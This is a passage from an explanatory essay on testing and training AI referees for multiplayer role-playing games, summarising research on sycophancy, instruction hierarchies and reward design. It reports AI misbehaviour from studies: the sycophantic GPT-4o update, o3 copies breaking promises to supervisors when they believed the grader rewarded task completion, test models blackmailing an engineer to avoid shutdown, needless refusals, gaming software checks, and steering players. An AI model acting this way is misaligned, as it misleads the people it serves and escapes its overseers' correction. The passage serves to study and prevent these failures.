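The test should vary details about the players that don't matter under the rules, such as gender, age, fluency in the game's language, or whether they say they are new to role-playing. It should also vary how politely they ask. The tester has to keep the character's abilities the same across these versions, because abilities should affect the ruling. A thief, for example, may be better than a knight at picking locks.

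Finding unequal treatment takes many repetitions, because the same model may rule differently on the same text. Suppose a referee wrongly refuses 5 percent of ordinary actions by male characters and 10 percent of the same actions by female characters. A tester would need about 430 rulings for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. CriticaLLM's refusal to let a woman explore alone is clear evidence of a biased ruling, but one case can't show how common the bias was.

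The tester would need to compare the pressure cases with an equally long session in which nobody pleads. If the referee gives Ana the sword in that session too, length alone can cause the error. Asking the referee to state the treasure rule just before her last request would show whether it had forgotten the rule or was failing to apply it. The pressure should sometimes come from Ana alone and sometimes from Ana, Chidi and Dara together, because a referee might resist one player but give in to three, treating them as a majority.

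The test should also have Ben try an ordinary leap after the others have spent the evening cheating, because GPT-5.2 served authorised users worse in the office test when other people were present. A referee that becomes suspicious of everyone would handle Ana's sword well but Ben's leap badly.

The objection cases test whether the referee can identify what a player can veto. Ben can't veto a risky jump by Ana's character, but he decides what happens to his own ring. A model that simply avoids conflict would let him block both.

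The test should score requests to stop separately, because a good average could hide a serious failure. The referee must stop when Ben asks, even if Ana immediately types "no, keep going", or Ben uses the box meant for moves, or he asks less directly, as in "I'm not enjoying this, can we skip ahead?" The test should also check that the referee doesn't ask why and that the removed material doesn't return three scenes later. Stopping by mistake when Ben's character is speaking to a jailer is also an error, but a small one, because Ben can say he wants to continue.

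A test would need many cases for even a perfect score to be convincing. A referee that ignored 1 percent of requests to stop would still have about a one in twenty chance of honoring 300 in a row. A platform with thousands of groups would encounter the failures that the test missed.

### What software can check

Software can score many of these cases if the game keeps a reliable record. In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), a player's text is only a proposal. A manager program uses the proposal and the recorded state of the world to select a sequence of operations to carry out, which may be empty. A tester can compare those operations with the ones the rules permit. If "add the king's sword to Ana's possessions" appears without an earlier roll on the treasure table, the referee has wrongly permitted it. A tester can also check whether Ben still has his ring,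 whether the companion is alive, and whether the referee called for a roll.

*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scored games this way. Each game consisted of events with conditions and effects. A program checked whether any event had occurred before its conditions were met and whether the model had then updated the numbers correctly. The main score was the share of rounds without an error. However, the simulated player picked at random from three actions the model had suggested, so nobody tried to break a rule. The method is still useful, but a test of referees needs players who can type any action they like.

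A correct record doesn't guarantee a correct story, as PAYADOR's non-existent bazooka showed. The narrator can also cancel a permitted action that no judge rejected. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives two examples from games based on James Bond films. In one, the player sent a message, but the narrator wrote that the player had deleted it unsent. In the other, the player pointed out two suspects, and the narrator responded as if neither existed. Both are wrongful refusals, but a program that checked only the judge's verdicts would count the actions as allowed.

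Someone therefore has to read the story. A second language model could first flag passages that seem to contradict the player's command or the record. But Yu and colleagues found that model and human ratings of their games agreed in some respects but not others, so people should check samples of both the flagged and unflagged passages.

A multiplayer test would also need human judges where the rules leave room for interpretation, such as whether an arrow can hit a ghost, whether Ana's rope should affect her roll, and whether the referee explained a refusal well enough. Chen and colleagues had a second GM review every case independently and a third check a tenth of them. They left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation because GMs disagree too much about those. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves much of a referee's job untested. A multiplayer test could keep the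 disputed cases and accept any ruling that a reasonable share of GMs would make, as long as the referee rules the same way for Chidi as for Ana.

The judges should not know which rulings came from a model. They also need to see the recorded state of the game, or they may miss errors like the wrongly denied quill in Song and colleagues' test. Human GMs should rule on the same cases under the same conditions, because a model's error rate is hard to interpret alone. If the human GMs wrongly refuse 8 percent of permitted actions, a model that wrongly refuses 5 percent is doing well.

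Simulated players make it practical to run thousands of cases, but they may plead or object in ways that people wouldn't. Yang and colleagues found that success in their scheduling test depended on which model played the users. A developer should therefore use several models as players and then observe a smaller number of real groups. Only real players can say privately whether they felt able to object, whether the refusals seemed fair, and whether they would play with the same referee again.

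## How a model could be trained to referee

The players who rate a referee in a test could also provide the ratings that train it. AI companies already train chatbots on people's approval. A model usually first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text (pre-training), then to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). People or other models then score its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

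In an ordinary chat, the person who asks for an answer is often the one who scores it. If Ana rates replies to "I leap it and find the king's sword", she will probably prefer one that gives her the sword. Ben, Chidi and Dara, who have been hunting for it too, don't rate the replies.

### Rewarding the player who asked

In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The few users who tried the update early seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. A company could make the same mistake if it judged an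 AI referee by asking each player whether they liked their last ruling.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training turns a bias in the ratings into a bias in the model's answers. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

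Suppose Ana gives 5 out of 5 if she gets the sword and 2 if she doesn't. (All the ratings in this section are invented.) If the model granted such requests with probability p before training, it will afterwards grant them with probability

p·e^(3β) / (p·e^(3β) + 1 − p)

A model that gave in 50 percent of the time before training would give in 82 percent of the time after training at β = 0.5, and 95 percent at β = 1. A model that started at 1 percent would reach only 4 percent at β = 0.5, because it produces few compliant answers for training to reinforce, but it would reach 80 percent at β = 2.

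Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with something false. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In Ana's case this is 3 points, and the first model would still give in half the time. A referee would need a larger penalty, and it should apply only when a command breaks a rule. Otherwise, the model would also learn to oppose Ana's ordinary leap.

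Ratings from other people may be less biased. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The two datasets also differ in their questions and tasks, so the raters' role may not explain the whole gap.

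Training for approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Earlier evidence is mixed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's pre-trained models.

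The example games used to fine-tune a referee matter as well as the ratings. If most of them show a narrator who accepts everything a player says, as in AI Dungeon, the model may learn to do the same before anyone has rated its responses.

### Four ratings and a majority

Suppose all four players rate the ruling on Ana's sword, and the model's reward is their average.

| Ruling | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dara | Mean |
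|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the sword | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.75 |
| The referee refuses | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

At β = 0.5, a model that gave in half the time before training would do so 82 percent of the time if trained on Ana's rating alone, which rewards giving in, but only 41 percent of the time if trained on the mean rating, which rewards refusing.

Suppose Ana, Chidi and Dara order Ben's character to hand over his gold, which breaks the rule against speaking for another player's character.

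| Ruling | Ana | Chidi | Dara | Ben | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The referee allows it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The referee refuses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |

The players might give the same ratings if Ben asked to end a scene that the others were enjoying. This time the mean rating would reward the model for breaking the rule, and it would learn to continue the scene.

Counting Ben's rating twice would fix this example, since refusing would then win by 3.8 to 3.4. But if seven players, rather than three, wanted his gold, they would outweigh his double rating. The reward could instead be the lowest rating anyone gives. That would protect Ben's gold, because refusing scores 3 and allowing scores 1. However, both rulings on the sword would score 2, so the model would learn nothing from them. A single player who hated a fair ruling could also set its reward.

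A better approach is to exclude rulings that violate a protected rule and use the players' mean rating only to choose among the rest. The referee could then learn from the ratings whether this group prefers a plain refusal or a joke about a tin sword, but never whether to take Ben's gold. The protected rules should be those that a majority of the players can't overturn, such as Ben's right to stop a scene.

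*HIPO* (2026) tests a related method on ordinary assistants. It uses constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward within set limits, to teach models to follow ranked instructions. In one example, a user wants a direct answer, but the model's instructions allow it to reply only with questions. *HIPO* compares the method with training on the user's satisfaction alone. Using the method to protect Ben from his friends would be a new application.

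### Training on ranked instructions

Models need training to follow a chain of command. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced the idea, ranking system messages first, users' messages second, and results from software last. OpenAI later added a rank for developers. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues trained a model to obey high-ranked instructions when a lower-ranked message contradicted them, using instructions that a program could check.

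Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, made the opposing messages adapt to the model during training:

1. Each task contains a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first model disobey. It tries the message out, sees the result and revises it until it runs out of attempts.
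3. The first model answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes obedient ones more likely.

This raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. People's attempts to break the model's instructions succeeded 11.7 percent of the time, down from 36.2 percent.

A model can also score well in such training by refusing everything suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential under the model's instructions. When they left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent. Even the full training slightly lowered the model's score on a measure of users' style preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40, so a company that judged its referee mainly by popularity might decide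 against such training.

Guo and colleagues did not test games, but the same method could teach a referee to handle the five commands.

| Command | What the model should learn | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| "I try to leap the chasm" | No rule forbids this, so call for a roll | It refuses because risky moves in training usually broke a rule |
| "I leap it and find the king's sword" | The treasure rule outranks Ana's claim | It rejects the leap along with the sword |
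| "Ben hands me his ring" | Ben keeps his ring | It also blocks a gift that Ben has confirmed |
| "The dead can now be revived" | The designer's rule outranks Dara's announcement | It still applies the rule after all four have voted to change it |
| "Please end this scene" | Any player may stop a scene, if the developer message says so | It obeys Ana when she then types "no, keep going" |

The failure with the sword follows from how Guo and colleagues define the ranking. The model starts with every possible reply, and each rank in turn removes the replies that break its instructions. If a rank's instructions would leave no replies, the model ignores them. The treasure rule removes every reply in which Ana simply finds the sword. No remaining reply can satisfy her whole sentence, so the model would ignore all of it, including the leap. Training examples for a referee should therefore reward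 it for separating the leap from the sword and letting her roll for the leap.

The method fails on Ben's request because it ranks roles rather than people. OpenAI's chain of command has the same gap when players disagree. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that simulating diverse conflicts improves this kind of training. For a shared game, the simulated conflicts should include ones between players of equal rank.

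### Rewards from the game's own software

Guo and colleagues' programs check only text, but a dungeon's software could also check what happened in the game. It could reward the referee for calling for a roll when Ana leaps, for adding only treasure that came from the table, and for moving Ben's ring only after he confirms. Dara's companion could return only if the log contained four votes. Requests to stop are harder to check, because a person would have to label in advance whether Ben was speaking as himself.

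The size of the penalties would determine how strict the referee became. If it loses *a* points for a wrongful permission and *b* points for a wrongful refusal, it scores best by refusing whenever it estimates the chance that a command breaks a rule at more than *b* / (*a* + *b*). With equal penalties, this threshold is 50 percent. If the penalty for a wrongful permission is four times as large, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and the referee would refuse an arrow shot at a ghost if it estimated a one in four chance that the rules forbade it.

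A referee could also learn to pass the software's checks without keeping the rules. If the software checked only the recorded possessions, the model could please Ana by telling her she had found the sword, without recording it. PAYADOR similarly narrated a bazooka that didn't exist.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow their grader (the automated process that scores their answers) over their developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

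Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using the tool would let it complete its task. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

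These were mostly coding tasks, and o3 is an old model. But a referee could fail in a similar way, following the treasure rule in training, where software checks it, and dropping it in a private game where it expects only the players' approval to count. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Adding more dungeons to training might not help, because a referee that follows the rules and one that only tries to satisfy the grader could earn the same rewards in all of them.

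A developer could adapt the experiment to test for this problem by training one copy of the referee on documents that say its grader rewards strict rulings, and another on documents that say its grader rewards happy players. If only the second copy gave Ana the sword, the referee would be following the grader rather than the rules.

### Training that researchers have tried on game masters

Some AI game masters get no special training. Berlaimont and colleagues built both the narrator and the judge in CriticaLLM by giving instructions to existing models. This needs less hardware than training one and lets a designer change a rule by editing a sentence, but the judge keeps whatever sycophancy the model already had. Other researchers, including Callison-Burch and colleagues and Sakellaridis, trained models on records of human play. This can teach a model how game masters talk, but it also teaches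 their mistakes and favouritism.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning in *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, but rewarded the GM model for guiding players, not for keeping rules. In their example, a GM wants the players to discover some goblins and says, "You notice some movements in the bushes". A second model, trained on games from a web forum, predicts which of 23 kinds of ability check the player will make next. The GM model receives 1 point if the prediction matches the intended check and 0 otherwise.

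Human raters judged whether replies were fluent, fitted the story and guided the player as intended. The best model trained this way met all three criteria about three times as often as a model that had neither explicit intentions nor this reward. The prediction model correctly predicted the real player's next check 71 percent of the time, close to the 76 percent for people.

A referee with this skill could refuse Ana's sword and then mention a locked chest on the far side, giving her a reason to make the leap. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a player's action was legal, and the GM earns a point for successful steering even if the player had no real choice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish subtle hints from railroading, or forcing players down a set path. They also modelled only one GM and one player.

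A referee trained with the same reward could learn to talk Ben out of ending a scene or Dara out of proposing a new rule. It might also give Chidi a hint to help him take Ben's ring if the story needed a theft. A developer could safely use the reward only to choose among replies the rules already allowed, and never after a request to stop.

### Teaching the reasons for the rules

No set of training games will contain every command that players think of. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested AI in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its values,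 the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also generalised better. The model trained on advice did best in an audit covering a wider range of behaviour, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits.

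Developers could build similar conversations for refereeing, though Kutasov and colleagues did not try this. A human GM might write that a player announced she had found the sword everyone was hunting for, and is upset that the GM said no. A good answer would explain that the others had spent three sessions searching, suggest a roll for what is actually there, and mention that she can ask the group for a different treasure rule.

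Similar conversations could teach the reasons for the rulings on the other four commands, such as why Ben alone decides about his ring. A model that had learned these reasons might also handle a case that no rule mentions, such as Chidi announcing that his character and Ben's are brothers. It could ask Ben before accepting the claim, because it changes Ben's character too.

The model may use the reasons for rules to excuse breaking them. If it learns that death is permanent to keep fights tense, it might decide that reviving Dara's companion after the fight would do no harm. The examples should therefore include cases where a rule seems pointless but the referee still applies it and tells the players how they can change it. They should also include short rulings, or the model may learn to lecture players before every roll.

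If another model grades the explanations, its instructions should be written carefully too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when it was trained with graders whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony than when the instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. Still, a grader that rewarded a referee for sounding supportive could teach it to give Ana the sword.

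Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Their experiments concerned serious misconduct, so the results don't show that a model would learn to make small rulings about treasure in the same way. A developer could combine advice to teach the reasons for rulings, software to reward correct ones, and players' ratings to improve the storytelling within the rules.

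The developer should not train the referee on the paired cases from the multiplayer test. The referee's score would rise, but nobody could tell whether it had learned to apply rules or only learned those cases. The rules should also vary across the training games. In some, players could declare treasure and dead characters could return, so a model that simply learned to refuse players' claims to swords would often be wrong.
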